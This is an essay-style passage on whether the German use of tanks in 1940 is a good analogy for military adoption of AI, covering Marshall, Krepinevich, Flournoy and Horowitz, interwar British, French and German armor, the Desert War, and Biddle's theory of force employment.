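# The blitzkrieg and combined-arms analogy for military adoption of AI

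## What the analogy claims and who uses it

The blitzkrieg analogy holds that military advantage from artificial intelligence (AI) will go to the country that best reorganizes and retrains its armed forces around the technology, whether or not that country invented it. The strategists who use the analogy, most of them American, base it on the history of the tank. Britain, France and Germany all had tanks between the world wars, but Germany used them differently, and in 1940 it defeated France in six weeks.

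Britain developed the tank to overcome trench warfare. From late 1914 the armies in France and Belgium faced each other across barbed wire, and machine guns and artillery cut down the infantry who tried to cross. The tank was an armored, tracked vehicle that could crush wire and drive over trenches. Britain first used it in battle on the Somme in September 1916, but the early machines were slow, broke down often and did not end the stalemate on their own. In May 1940, German tank divisions with strong air support crossed the river Meuse, broke through the French line and reached the Channel coast ten days after the offensive began. That cut off the Allied armies in Belgium, and France signed an armistice on June 22.

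Blitzkrieg ("lightning war") is the popular name for Germany's fast mechanized campaigns of 1939 to 1941. Many accounts credit their success to combined arms, the use of tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Historians dispute that blitzkrieg was ever a formal doctrine, meaning an army's official teaching on how to fight. The Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* calls it a myth that German officers set out to build a new theory of war, and says they applied existing tactics on a larger scale.

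The analogy also depends on distinguishing the invention of a technology from its adoption, which is the buying, reorganizing, training and doctrinal change that put it to military use. The *Modern War Journal* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at the US Army's academy at West Point, summarizes the idea: "Technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability."

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument makes six claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

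1. Britain, France and Germany had similar machines by 1940. Counts of tanks and comparisons of their guns, armor and radios can settle this.
2. The three armies organized and trained around those machines in different ways. Manuals, unit structures and reports of exercises would show it.
3. Germany won quickly. Nobody disputes this, though it is a single campaign.
4. The difference in adoption caused the difference in result. Here the evidence has to separate adoption from everything else that differed in 1940, including the plan of attack, the quality of the generals and luck. One campaign cannot do that, so studies of many battles and many innovations matter.
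5. Rivals will have roughly equal access to AI. This is a forecast about diffusion, the spread of a technology or a way of fighting from its first user to others, and it depends on chips, software, skilled people and secrecy.
6. Adoption will therefore decide who gains from AI. For this to follow, AI has to resemble the tank in the ways that mattered in 1940, and armed forces have to differ in how well they reorganize around it.

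A reader could accept the analogy's history but not its forecast. They could agree that Germany won the Battle of France because of how it organized its forces, and still expect AI to favor whoever owns the most computing power.

### From the Office of Net Assessment to AI

The American version of the argument goes back to Andrew Marshall, who for more than forty years directed the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that compares the long-term military position of the United States with that of its rivals. Soviet theorists believed that new sensors and precise long-range weapons were about to transform war, and Marshall wanted to know whether they were right. On January 24, 1991, early in the air campaign against Iraq, he and a military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, discussed how they might recognize a new "blitzkrieg." Krepinevich's study circulated inside the government in July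 1992 and was published a decade later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002).

In it Krepinevich argued that new weapons change the character of war only when armed forces combine them with new operational concepts (ideas about how to fight a campaign) and new organizations. Marshall acknowledges in the foreword that this thinking draws on the 1920s and 1930s, a period he used to gauge the scale of the change he expected. The British army was the cautionary example. It had led the world in mechanized warfare in 1918 and had some of the best tank theorists, but it could not make the organizational change that a German-style force required.

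But Krepinevich did not attribute all of this to organizational failure. After the losses of the First World War, British governments hoped to avoid sending an army to the Continent, while Germany could not stay out of a continental war. The Treaty of Versailles had also stripped Germany of its tanks and aircraft, so its officers had no old equipment to protect. A defense ministry cannot reproduce these circumstances through reform. Krepinevich's comparison of land and sea warfare shows another limit of the analogy. Germany dominated on land from 1939 to 1942 because it alone had made the right choice. At sea, the United States and Japan both saw what aircraft carriers could do, and neither gained the same dominance. This suggests that adopting a technology well gives the greatest advantage when the other side adopts it badly.

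Marshall's office soon replaced "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", largely because some readers thought the older phrase referred only to technology. In a memo of August 1993, which Lawrence (2025) posted in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, Marshall called for a more active search for changes in doctrine, concepts and organization. He stated the interwar lesson most clearly in a memo of May 1994, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011). The countries that did well had worked out their concepts, changed their organizations, trained, and written doctrine. He wrote that America's task was to be "the leader in this even more than in the development of technology".

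Marshall restricted that lesson to "the first few years of the war", but others tend to omit the restriction when they repeat it. Overy (2024) points out in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of a later book by Krepinevich, that the German lead was very short and that by the end of the war the Allies were fighting in the same way with far more tanks and aircraft. He judges that the American lead in precision weapons, which the 1991 war against Iraq made famous, has also become slim as China and Russia caught up.

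Marshall's office commissioned history as well as strategy. The report page of Ohio State University's *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations* (1987) lists the office as sponsor, and the office also handled the release of the interwar volume that Millett and Murray (1986) edited, *On The Effectiveness Of Military Institutions*. Murray (2002) writes in *Two Lectures* that he and Allan Millett began their later study of interwar innovation at Marshall's request. That study became *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period*, which compares seven military powers. Because the same office sponsored both the policy argument and much of the scholarship behind it, they should not count as independent evidence.

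Murray had the same patron but was not an uncritical supporter. He warned that historians who work backward from the breakthrough on the Meuse easily find the decisions that led to it but leave out the arguments and accidents. Military Strategy Magazine cites him for the view that such changes, including blitzkrieg, were cumulative. Lawrence, also a military historian, prefers to speak of an evolution in military affairs. In *Military Transformation and Legacy Forces*, Murray and O'Leary (2002) used the 1940 offensive to argue that an armed force can gain a revolutionary capability by transforming only part of itself.

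In a later essay, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied Marshall's framework to AI, looking for technological change, new military systems, new ways of operating and new organizations. CSET found movement on the first two and very little on the others, and concluded that neither the United States nor China had altered its military organization because of AI. At the time, the Pentagon's main effort to link sensors and weapons across the services was still at an early stage. The essay also oversimplifies the German case by describing the organizational change as separating tanks from soldiers on foot. It omits the motorized infantry, guns and engineers that accompanied the tanks and made the method combined arms.

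### Flournoy's story and the tank radios

Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 2009 to 2012, used Marshall's example in the debate on AI in a Financial Times podcast, which CNAS's *Are the US and China entering a Cold War?* (2021) dates to April 8, 2021. The story circulates in a paraphrase by Rashmee, in *AI, the tank and the 'blitzkrieg' concept*, who somewhat tentatively traces it to Marshall. In this paraphrase, Britain fielded the tank in the First World War without great effect. The Germans later arrived at blitzkrieg by putting younger field-grade officers (majors and colonels) in a room and requiring them to use the new technology, break current doctrine, and win. Flournoy argued that the American military needs to do the same kind of thinking now.

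The story comes without a historical source, and it fits badly with what historians have documented. The nearest real event is the review that Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army in the early 1920s, ordered after the First World War. According to Murray, Seeckt set up fifty-seven committees and asked them for short studies of what had been unexpected in the war, how well prewar views had dealt with it, what guidelines the new weapons had led to, and which problems remained unsolved. None of these questions required officers to use the tank, which the peace treaty denied them, or to break with doctrine. Murray writes that the studies provided an intellectual framework that only "eventually" produced the combined-arms doctrine of 1940, so a reformer who takes the anecdote literally would expect far too much from one workshop.

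Flournoy makes a more careful case in her own published words. Shortly before the Biden administration took office, she told Gary in *The Flournoy Doctrine* that the power of a new technology comes "when you allow it to change how you operate", and that people need chances to "break out of current doctrine". The second phrase is nearly identical to one of the three rules, so the paraphrase probably captures her meaning. Blank (2020) records in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War* that she told a Stanford class the hardest task was developing new operational concepts. She also described firms that win a Pentagon demonstration and then hear that a production contract is two and a half years away. She quoted the former Google chief Eric Schmidt to Schneider in *Michèle Flournoy on The US-China Strategic Calculus*: "DoD does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem."

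Much of what Flournoy means by adoption here is purchasing, and the history of the tank offers few lessons about that. Britain bought tanks, but its army then had trouble deciding how to use them. Flournoy comes closer to that problem in a 2021 conversation with Miklaucic, *An Interview with the Honorable Michèle Flournoy*, where she suggests that concept development may be the key part of getting new capabilities into the force. She wants officers to test competing ideas against each other in war games, since she doubts that a bureaucracy writing consensus documents will find them. If the history of the tank supports any part of her program, it supports this one.

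Breaking Defense, a military news site, drew a different lesson from 1940 in a report on a talk by Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The reporter argued that Germany won because its commanders made decisions faster, not because of its tanks or aircraft. German doctrine was more flexible, and every vehicle that could take a radio had one, while most French tank commanders had to use signal flags. AI might give a similar advantage by automating staff work that now takes hours or days, such as cross-checking intelligence reports and briefing the commander.

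The reasoning comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. If one side completes the cycle faster, the other side's decisions are out of date before it can carry them out. Boyd was also among the writers of the early 1980s who built a theory of maneuver warfare partly on German successes in the Second World War, as The Dupuy Institute recounts. The radio comparison therefore comes from a different source than Marshall's. It implies that an army can gain a good deal by using AI to run its existing force faster, while the tank comparison implies that the army has to build a different force.

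The French case suggests that equipment and doctrine are hard to separate. Small Wars Journal reports that the French army spent 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment from 1923 to 1939, and that its slow, carefully scheduled way of fighting could rely on field telephones. French tanks lacked radios at least partly because French doctrine had little use for them, so supplying radios alone might have changed little.

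Groen's own comparison was with 1914. He recalled cavalry with lances riding into machine guns, and feared that traditional planning staffs would do the equivalent against an enemy using AI. The choice of 1914 matters because the armies on both sides failed to adapt and the result was stalemate. In 2002 Murray also thought the years from 1872 to 1914 might be more relevant to the present than the interwar period, according to the letter introducing his two lectures. The battles of 1918 had already shown combined arms, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare in early form, which gave interwar officers a rough guide that officers before 1914 lacked.

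### Horowitz and the aircraft carrier

The political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts only part of the analogy. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he agrees that the effect of a technology depends mostly on how organizations use it. But he classes AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine as a general-purpose technology, with many uses across the economy and the armed forces, and says this makes it broader than a tank. He also separates technology from military innovation, a major change in how a force fights that is intended to produce more military power. He wrote that AI might make such innovations possible, but that no military use of it yet counted as one. Its use in war was "not even yet analogous to the first use of the tank", let alone to German combined arms in the Second World War. This assessment dates from 2018,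 when his main American example was Project Maven, a program to automate the analysis of drone video.

Horowitz draws his main warning from the Royal Navy. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it had the best battleship fleet in the world and saw the carrier chiefly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Horowitz fears that the United States could likewise lose its lead in AI to a rival that makes better use of the technology. The lesson applies particularly to leading powers, because their success with an old method makes a new one harder to imagine. As with the tank, though, Britain's choices reflected its needs as well as its habits. Krepinevich points out that the Royal Air Force controlled the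 aircraft on British carriers, and that Britain, so close to Europe, needed floating airfields less than a country planning to fight across the Pacific.

Horowitz applies the Battle of France to a scenario in which commercial companies drive AI forward and military uses stay close to civilian ones. The technology would then spread quickly, no country would keep a technical lead for long, and skill in designing forces, training and plans would separate the great powers. He offers 1940 as the most extreme case of what could be at stake. In his alternative scenario, the most important military AI comes out of defense research that outsiders cannot easily copy, or needs more computing power than most countries can afford. Early movers would then keep their advantage for longer, and the premise of equal access would fail. Even so, he expects organization to matter among the few powers that have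 the technology, since one of them could make the technical advance and still fail to use it.

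## How Britain, France and Germany used the tank, 1919 to 1942

Britain, France and Germany came out of the First World War with little evidence of what tanks could do. *Armored warfare* (Murray and Millett, 2012), the opening chapter of the interwar study that Marshall requested, is the standard comparison of the three armies. It notes that when the war ended, the tank's builders and crews had not thought beyond breaking into the enemy's trenches. J. F. C. Fuller, a British staff officer, had planned to send tanks against German headquarters in 1919, but the war ended first. Each army had to decide for itself what tanks would do after a breakthrough.

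### What each army took from 1918

Germany studied the lessons of the First World War more thoroughly than Britain or France did. Murray counts only two major efforts to do so: Seeckt's committees and a study by the headquarters of the American commander, John Pershing. The German work concentrated on tactics and neglected strategy, and Murray thinks Germany went on to repeat nearly all its strategic mistakes. Seeckt was candid about the gaps in his army's tactical knowledge. In January 1922, after an exercise in the Harz mountains, he approved the idea behind it, wrote that much about the tactical use of motor vehicles was still unclear, and told all his staffs to study the report.

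The resulting doctrine was quite conservative in that it used engines and radios to speed up an existing method. By 1918 German infantry had learned to slip around strongpoints while artillery pinned down the defenders. Kuo (2021) compares British and German armor in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* and notes that the Germans considered and dropped two more radical ideas. Seeckt wanted a small professional army that would strike before the enemy could mobilize, but the Ruhr crisis of 1923 convinced the army that his estimates were too optimistic. Other officers proposed guerrilla war against an invader, but this failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. By 1932 the army had committed to using tanks within a mechanized force of all arms.

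The French army also drew on 1918, but on the carefully planned attacks that had worked for the Allies. Its doctrine was the "methodical battle", in which senior commanders divided an attack into short, timed steps. Infantry and tanks advanced to a set line behind an artillery bombardment, then waited while the guns moved up and the staff prepared the next step. Many French tanks served in battalions that moved at the pace of the infantry. Small Wars Journal notes that this doctrine did not abandon the offensive, and it did make the arms work together. But a commander could not easily change the plan once the enemy had upset it.

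British manuals after 1919 taught the methods that had won the war, with artillery suppressing the enemy's guns and trenches while infantry and tanks advanced together. During the 1920s the army moved away from these methods. Historians agree that British tanks later fought with too little help from infantry and artillery, but they disagree about why.

### Did Britain fail to innovate?

Until the 1980s, the dominant explanation for Britain's record with the tank was that reactionary generals had held back a few visionaries. It came from Basil Liddell Hart, a retired captain who became Britain's best-known writer on tanks. Murray and Millett warn that hasty judgments after the Second World War distorted the history of armored warfare. Even so, Kuo places Murray among the scholars who think Britain failed to innovate, and cites him on the cavalry's attachment to its horses.

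Kuo argues that Britain innovated a great deal but chose the wrong innovation. Every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanization, and they disagreed mostly about its pace. Most cavalry officers tried to make mechanization work once the army decided to take away their horses. The army adopted armored maneuver, the idea that formations made up almost entirely of tanks could win battles with little help from other arms. Liddell Hart wrote that the tank would "swallow" the infantryman, the field gunner and the engineer, and Fuller thought it absurd to make fast tanks and slow infantry fight together.

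Kuo explains this choice with a theory that armed forces are more likely to adopt harmful innovations when their commitments grow while their money and manpower shrink, a combination Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers stop believing that their existing methods can do the job. They become more open to radical proposals, interpret test results generously, and pay for the new force by cutting the old one. If commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both, the force can test new ideas slowly and keep what already works.

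The British army fits the description of a wicked mismatch. After 1918 it had to police an empire covering a quarter of the world's land, and from 1925 it had to help guarantee the borders of France, Belgium and Germany. Within two years of the armistice it had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and it kept renewing that assumption until 1932. An all-tank force seemed to offer a solution. Fuller estimated that one of his proposed divisions would be worth at least four existing ones in a great war, and more in a colonial war. The German army was also poor in the 1920s, but it had one main task, and the government shared its aim of escaping the Versailles restrictions.

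### The exercises of 1927, 1928 and 1934

Britain was the first to test its ideas. In 1927 it assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force, the first fully mechanized brigade, and set it against an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry. The mechanized force had to take a piece of high ground, but the infantry marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same infantry division, now with some tanks, armored cars and extra artillery, fought the renamed Experimental Armored Force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate. The director of the maneuvers, Major General Sir John Burnett-Stuart, said openly that he had designed that year's exercises to expose the force's limitations.

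Neither result made the enthusiasts more cautious. Liddell Hart concluded that armored and unarmored vehicles did not mix and that the force should consist mainly of tanks. He also complained that the umpires marked anti-tank guns with flags, which were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", when no real infantry division could afford so many guns. Field Marshal Sir George Milne, then head of the army, told the force that it was working on the right lines and proposed a permanent armored brigade similar to Liddell Hart's design.

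Kuo treats this as wishful thinking, but the evidence was more ambiguous. The force of 1927 combined tanks with artillery, engineers and a machine-gun battalion, and its mixture of tracked and wheeled vehicles could move together only very slowly. An observer could reasonably conclude either that the other arms needed better vehicles or that the tanks should leave them behind. The army had too little money to find out which was right. Into the early 1930s, a single experimental medium tank could cost more than the whole annual budget for tank experiments.

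The 1934 trial came closer to testing combined arms, and its failure did more damage. Colonel Percy Hobart, who commanded the new 1st Tank Brigade, wanted it to make deep advances on its own. George Lindsay, another leading tank officer, wanted to place it inside a mechanized division of all arms. They agreed to combine the brigade temporarily with an infantry brigade and mechanized artillery, under Lindsay's command. This Mobile Force had three days to break through and destroy supply and command centers behind an infantry division. The defenders moved motorized units behind the force and blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership, and Hobart's idea of an independent tank brigade gained support. The army turned away from Lindsay's mixed division, which was the better idea, even though poor preparation and restrictive umpiring had contributed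 to the defeat.

These choices shaped the units that Britain took to war. Official pamphlets in 1929 and 1931 described tank brigades winning battles without the other arms. The armored division lost supporting troops in the later 1930s, and its last prewar version had only one infantry battalion. During the war the standard became four. Britain also kept slow, heavily armored tanks to support the infantry, so it did not rely entirely on armored maneuver. Cooperation between the arms was still more important because most British tanks carried a two-pounder gun that had no high-explosive shell. They needed artillery to attack the crews of anti-tank guns.

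German officers followed the British exercises and came to a different conclusion. Heinz Guderian, whose tanks later broke through on the Meuse, wrote that the exercises, his reading of history and German trials with mock-up tanks persuaded him in 1929 that tanks alone could not be decisive (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). He wrote this after the event and had a reputation to protect, but his account agrees with German training, which taught tank crews to work with infantry, artillery and engineers. Kuo adds that German tank divisions also turned out to have too many tanks for their supporting troops. The German advantage was a better balance and more practice at working together.

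### The balance in May 1940

Germany attacked in 1940 with about 2,400 tanks. France alone had more than 3,000, and the British, Belgians and Dutch added to that total. According to Weapons and Warfare, the best tanks were French, and radio was the only major German technical advantage. The main difference was how the armies grouped their tanks. Germany put nearly all of its tanks in ten tank divisions that had trained as complete units. France had some balanced mechanized divisions in its cavalry, but it spread many of its other tanks among infantry-support battalions and set up its first heavy armored divisions only in the winter before the attack.

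The rest of the German army looked much like the army of 1918. Of the more than one hundred divisions in the campaign, Weapons and Warfare counts only ten tank and ten motorized divisions. In *Nature of the German Army*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro counts seven armored divisions out of forty-five in Army Group A, which made the main attack. Wawro says horses drew 85 percent of the army, while DiNardo and Murray, in *Mechanized Juggernaut or Military Anachronism?*, put the share that relied on them at about 75 percent. An official count in March 1939, reproduced in Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army*, listed 590,250 horses for 3.7 million men, though motor vehicles already outnumbered horse-drawn ones. Tuck (2023) notes that the German army of the Second World War used more horses than the British army of the First.

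The small part of the army that had reorganized around the tank made the breakthrough. It is harder to say whether it would have succeeded against a differently placed enemy. Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, argues that German victory was not inevitable and that both sides had solid military systems and sound plans. Murray subtitled his essay on May 1940 "Contingency and Fragility of the German RMA" (revolution in military affairs).

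Allied deployment contributed a great deal to France's defeat in 1940. The French command expected the main attack in Belgium and sent its best mobile divisions north to meet it. The early German plan put the main effort there too, but in February 1940 the German high command moved it to the Ardennes, a hilly forest that France had covered with weaker troops. The Few Good Men's *The Blitzkrieg Legend by Karl Heinz Frieser* reprints passages in which Frieser describes the airborne landings in the Netherlands mainly as a way to draw attention away from the main attack at Sedan, on the Meuse. By the time the French understood where the main attack was, their strongest reserves were in the wrong place.

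The crossing was an example of combined arms. On May 13 German aircraft bombed the French positions for hours, and infantry and engineers then crossed the river in rubber boats. The tanks, which could not have crossed on their own, followed once the engineers had built a bridge.

*Victory in the West 1940: Accident or Design*, a review of Frieser's book in Quarterly Review, argues against giving chance too much credit. German tanks had radios because Guderian had ordered them, and the radios let crews exploit unforeseen openings. The point about preparation is fair, but it does not explain why the opening at Sedan was so large. German organization and training made a fast breakthrough possible, and the Allied deployment made it far more destructive.

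British armor arrived in France late and inadequately equipped, and it played a small part in the campaign. The campaign is therefore mostly useful for comparing Germany with France, and evidence on British armored maneuver has to come from later battles.

### The Desert War

Kuo looks for that evidence in Libya and Egypt between February 1941 and November 1942. Conditions there should have favored Britain. The desert was open ground for fast tanks, Hobart had trained British armor there before the war, and British forces began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than the Germans and Italians.

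The British still lost repeatedly. In May and June 1941 two of their offensives failed to reach the besieged port of Tobruk. A third, Operation Crusader, relieved it at the end of the year, but they lost far too many tanks. At Gazala, between May 26 and June 21, 1942, the German commander Erwin Rommel defeated the British Eighth Army, took Tobruk and drove on into Egypt.

British tank units went looking for German tanks, expecting an armored battle to decide the campaign. The Germans placed anti-tank guns well forward and drew the British onto them, while saving their own tanks for attacking supply columns, infantry and headquarters. Artillery could have suppressed those guns, but the British armored divisions usually left their artillery and infantry in the rear. In Operation Crusader the Eighth Army had far more field guns, yet German tank divisions typically had more artillery support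 where the fighting took place. British doctrine also treated the tank as the main defense against other tanks, so infantry commanders refused to move without tanks nearby, which scattered the armor.

Commanders at the time gave much the same explanation. General Sir Claude Auchinleck partly blamed the defeat at Gazala on the armor's failure to cooperate closely with infantry and artillery. Rommel contrasted the all-tank British armored divisions with his own mixed ones.

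The Eighth Army recovered first in defense. At El Alamein in July 1942, massed artillery stopped Rommel's advance, but British counterattacks still went badly. Infantry took their objectives at night, but their supporting weapons failed to reach them, and German tanks destroyed whole brigades at dawn. At Alam Halfa, from August 30, British tanks and anti-tank guns waited in the folds of a ridge until the Germans came within 300 yards, then opened fire, and more than a hundred field guns joined in. The army spent most of the next two months retraining under General Bernard Montgomery. Each infantry division rehearsed its attack in full, and the artillery revived First World War methods, including the creeping barrage, a line of shellfire that moves forward just ahead of the infantry.

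The second Battle of El Alamein opened on October 23 with an artillery attack that destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns. Montgomery had expected the battle to last ten to twelve days and told his medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. It lasted twelve days, and the army suffered 13,110 dead, wounded and missing. The accuracy of his forecasts shows that he understood the kind of battle he was planning, but not that the older methods caused the victory or that no other method could have won with fewer casualties.

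Other explanations for the British victory at El Alamein remain possible. Grounded Curiosity's *Second Battle of El Alamein* reports the common view that Montgomery simply wore Rommel down with superior resources. Kuo can answer that Britain had already lost several battles despite superior numbers. Numbers alone were therefore not enough, but by October the Eighth Army also had better anti-tank guns and new American tanks. Kuo also rules out Rommel's generalship as an explanation because he commanded through most of the period, but his generalship could have declined during that time. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategic Misfortunes* argues that Rommel's skills peaked at Gazala and that his favorite maneuver, a wide sweep around the British left flank, badly strained his supplies. That sweep was also much harder at El Alamein, because the Qattara Depression, a vast area of low, difficult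 ground, closed off the southern end of the line.

Kuo's case is strongest on the details of the fighting. Tanks charged anti-tank guns without artillery support, as prewar critics had feared. The army did better in defense once its artillery, infantry and tanks worked together. The armored divisions, which kept the habits of armored maneuver longest, still performed poorly in the final battle.

### What three armies can prove

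Kuo treats Britain as the only direct test of the theory here. The theory predicts that a wicked mismatch tends to produce harmful innovation, but it doesn't predict whether an army under less pressure will innovate well. The German case therefore shows only that a healthier process was possible. Kuo chose Britain partly because existing theories had trouble explaining the outcome there.

The armies also differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of doctrine. Germany began large-scale rearmament earlier than Britain and France, so its troops had more time to train with modern tanks. Germany prepared for a war in central Europe, while Britain also had to equip its army for colonial policing. France had to protect its northern industry and cooperate with Belgium, which stayed neutral until the Germans invaded. Any of these differences could have affected both the doctrine an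 army chose and how well it fought.

Still, the comparison supports, if anything, adopting a sound doctrine and keeping the older skills it depends on, rather than adoption as such. Britain wrote tank manuals, built tank formations and ran exercises with them before anyone else, but its armor then did badly for more than a year on ground that suited it. France also had a coherent but slow doctrine for its tanks. The rule-breaking officers in Flournoy's story are more like Hobart and Fuller than like the German staff.

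Reformers need some way to recognize a sound doctrine before a war. Otherwise, advice to adopt one only tells them to do whatever the winner did. The British army had some evidence to guide it. German guns had destroyed its tanks in the First World War, and after the 1927 exercises both the commander of the experimental force and the general staff warned that tanks attacking such guns would need supporting fire. The army did not act on this warning in the twelve years before the Second World War.

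## Theories tested on many battles and innovations

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons, did more than technology or numbers to decide the land battles of the twentieth century. Horowitz argues in his adoption capacity theory that who gains when a new way of fighting appears depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. The blitzkrieg analogy relies on both claims, though either could be true without the other.

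### The modern system

By 1914 firepower was so lethal that massed troops crossing open ground were likely to die. Better weapons have since increased the range at which this happens. Armies still have to move to take ground. Biddle uses the term "modern system" for the methods, in use since 1918, that let them do so and survive.

In combat, troops use cover, such as a ditch that stops bullets, and concealment, such as a hedge that only blocks the enemy's view. They spread out so that one shell cannot kill many and a small fold in the ground can hide each group. Some suppress the defenders, firing to keep their heads down, while others move. The safest route is different for every group, so junior leaders have to choose it themselves, which Biddle calls small-unit independent maneuver. Combined arms uses one type of force to protect another from the dangers that remain, as when artillery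 suppresses an anti-tank gun that tanks cannot safely approach.

Across a whole campaign, the defender needs time to respond to a concentrated attack. An attacker can mass troops at a chosen point by accepting weakness elsewhere, and the defender rarely knows in advance where that point will be. Defenders therefore place their positions one behind another and hold back large reserves. The forward positions delay the attack while the reserves move toward it. An attacker who gets through before the reserves arrive can overrun headquarters and supplies in the rear, while a more cautious attacker takes a limited amount of ground and stops.

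Better weapons widen the gap between armies that use the modern system well and armies that do not. In a hypothetical example, two armies have 100 vehicles each, but one leaves 80 exposed and the other leaves five. If a weapon destroys a fifth of the exposed vehicles, the first army loses 16 and the second loses one. If an improved weapon destroys three-fifths, the first loses 48 and the second loses three. Somebody who watched only the first army would conclude that the new weapon had transformed war. Biddle thinks many observers made this mistake about the 1991 war against Iraq. When both sides use the modern system, he finds surprisingly little change in results over the century.

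Many armies have failed to master these methods, even though they are not secret. Defense in depth means giving up territory, which is hard for a government with cities or factories near the border. Independent junior officers can look dangerous to a dictator. Conscripts who serve briefly may never learn the skills, and ethnic or class divisions can destroy the trust that delegation requires.

Biddle therefore rejects the familiar story that machine guns caused the stalemate of the First World War and tanks, aircraft and radios ended it in the Second. Armies had worked out how to advance under fire by 1918, mostly without tanks, and the Germans used the same methods with motorized forces in 1940. This fits the conservative doctrine that Seeckt's army wrote. Tanks were still important, because the Germans broke through in March 1918 but could not exploit the gap, whereas in 1940 their tank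 divisions advanced through the gaps in the French line faster than the French could bring up reserves.

### Three battles

Biddle chose two of his three historical cases because their outcomes differed from what one would predict from weapons and numbers. The first is Operation Michael, the German offensive on the Somme that began on March 21, 1918. The Germans had very few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, at a time when firepower is supposed to have made defense dominant. But they broke through, because their assault troops used the new methods and the British defenses were shallow. Biddle considers whether the thick fog that morning or the heavy massing of German troops in places could explain the breakthrough, but finds both insufficient. However, fog is a form of concealment, and one battle cannot show how much it helped.

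Operation Goodwood, from July 18 to 20, 1944, is the reverse case. After about 2,000 heavy and medium bombers had struck the German positions, the British Second Army attacked from a small bridgehead east of Caen, in Normandy, with three armored divisions and more than a thousand tanks. The attack should have succeeded if tanks, aircraft and numbers decide battles.

The German command on that front had 377 tanks and assault guns, 194 artillery pieces and 272 rocket launchers, which HistoryNet describes as far more than the Allies expected. *The Final Battle for Normandy*, a British government booklet, describes the German defenses as successive belts, with a reserve of Panther and Tiger tanks beyond the fourth. It says Montgomery probably knew it was optimistic to expect much from bombing such deep and scattered positions.

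The bombs stunned the forward German infantry, and for the first few miles the British tanks moved quickly. Then the attack broke down, much as earlier attacks in the desert had. The armored divisions had to cross a few bridges and advance one behind another on a narrow front. The leading division's infantry stayed back to clear villages, and most of the artillery was still west of the river Orne, out of range of the ridge the tanks were trying to take. German anti-tank guns in the villages and on the ridge fired on tanks in open fields, and the German armored reserve counterattacked. The leading division lost 126 tanks on the first day.

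In three days the attackers took the rest of Caen and advanced about seven miles at most. British and Canadian casualties were between 3,500 and 5,500. Counts of the attackers' tank losses vary from about 250 to nearly 500, partly because many damaged tanks were later repaired. The Germans lost perhaps 75 to 100 tanks.

Whether Goodwood failed depends on what Montgomery wanted. The booklet suggests that he had to promise the air commanders a decisive breakthrough to get their bombers, and that Lieutenant General Miles Dempsey, who conceived the operation, believed in one. Montgomery's defenders say he meant to hold German armor in the east while the Americans prepared their own attack. Biddle considers this possibility, but a limited aim would not explain why the tanks advanced without infantry or artillery support.

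The American attack, Operation Cobra, began a week later behind another huge bombardment and did break through. MIT Defense and Arms Control Studies Program's *Breakthroughs* covers both operations along with other armored offensives of 1944. The Germans facing Cobra had much less depth and few reserves, as Biddle's theory requires for a breakthrough. They also had far fewer tanks, since most of the German armor was opposite the British. Numbers and force employment both favored the Americans, so Cobra cannot separate their effects the way Goodwood does.

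Biddle's third case is Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. Before it began, even the closest public estimate of American casualties was more than twice the true figure, and some official projections were more than 200 times too high. Afterward, most analysts credited precision weapons. Biddle notes that many Iraqi units survived the bombing and fought back, and that US Marines with older equipment also won with few casualties. He attributes the outcome to the interaction between advanced weapons and an Iraqi army that had left itself exposed. The Marines' success is weaker evidence than it looks, because they too fought badly prepared Iraqis while the United States controlled the air.

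### The simulation and the statistics

Biddle had no real example of a well-handled Iraqi army to study, so he simulated one on a computer. He used the Battle of 73 Easting, a tank fight in the Iraqi desert on February 26, 1991, which analysts had reconstructed in unusual detail. Iraqi crews there sat behind piled sand that gave away their positions, and they had too little warning of the American approach. *Military Power* reports that the Americans lost two armored vehicles in the simulation of the battle as fought. When Biddle corrected the Iraqi errors but left the weapons unchanged, average American losses rose to 48.3.

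Correcting only one of the errors did not save the Iraqis, because American weapons could exploit whatever exposure was left. When other runs removed American advantages such as thermal sights, which show warm objects through darkness and blowing sand, the errors mattered less. The simulation supports Biddle's claim that tactics and technology magnify each other. It also shows that partial competence can be useless against good technology. These results are only as reliable as the combat model, whose rules include assumptions about how easily a gunner finds a hidden tank.

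Biddle's statistical tests are less direct, because none of the available data sets recorded how each side fought. He looked instead for patterns that should appear if his theory is right. For example, if weapons became deadlier to exposed armies but not to others, the loss-exchange ratio (the casualties an army suffers divided by those it inflicts) should vary more widely as the century goes on. He used three collections of data, on wars, battles and weapons, with rough stand-ins such as nationality for the quality of force employment. The standard theories about numbers and technology failed most of the tests he could apply to them, while his own passed most of its tests. But the battle data cover only 18 of the century's 46 wars between states, and 85 percent of the 381 battles involve the United States, Israel or Germany, so patterns in the sample may be specific to those three countries'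 armies.

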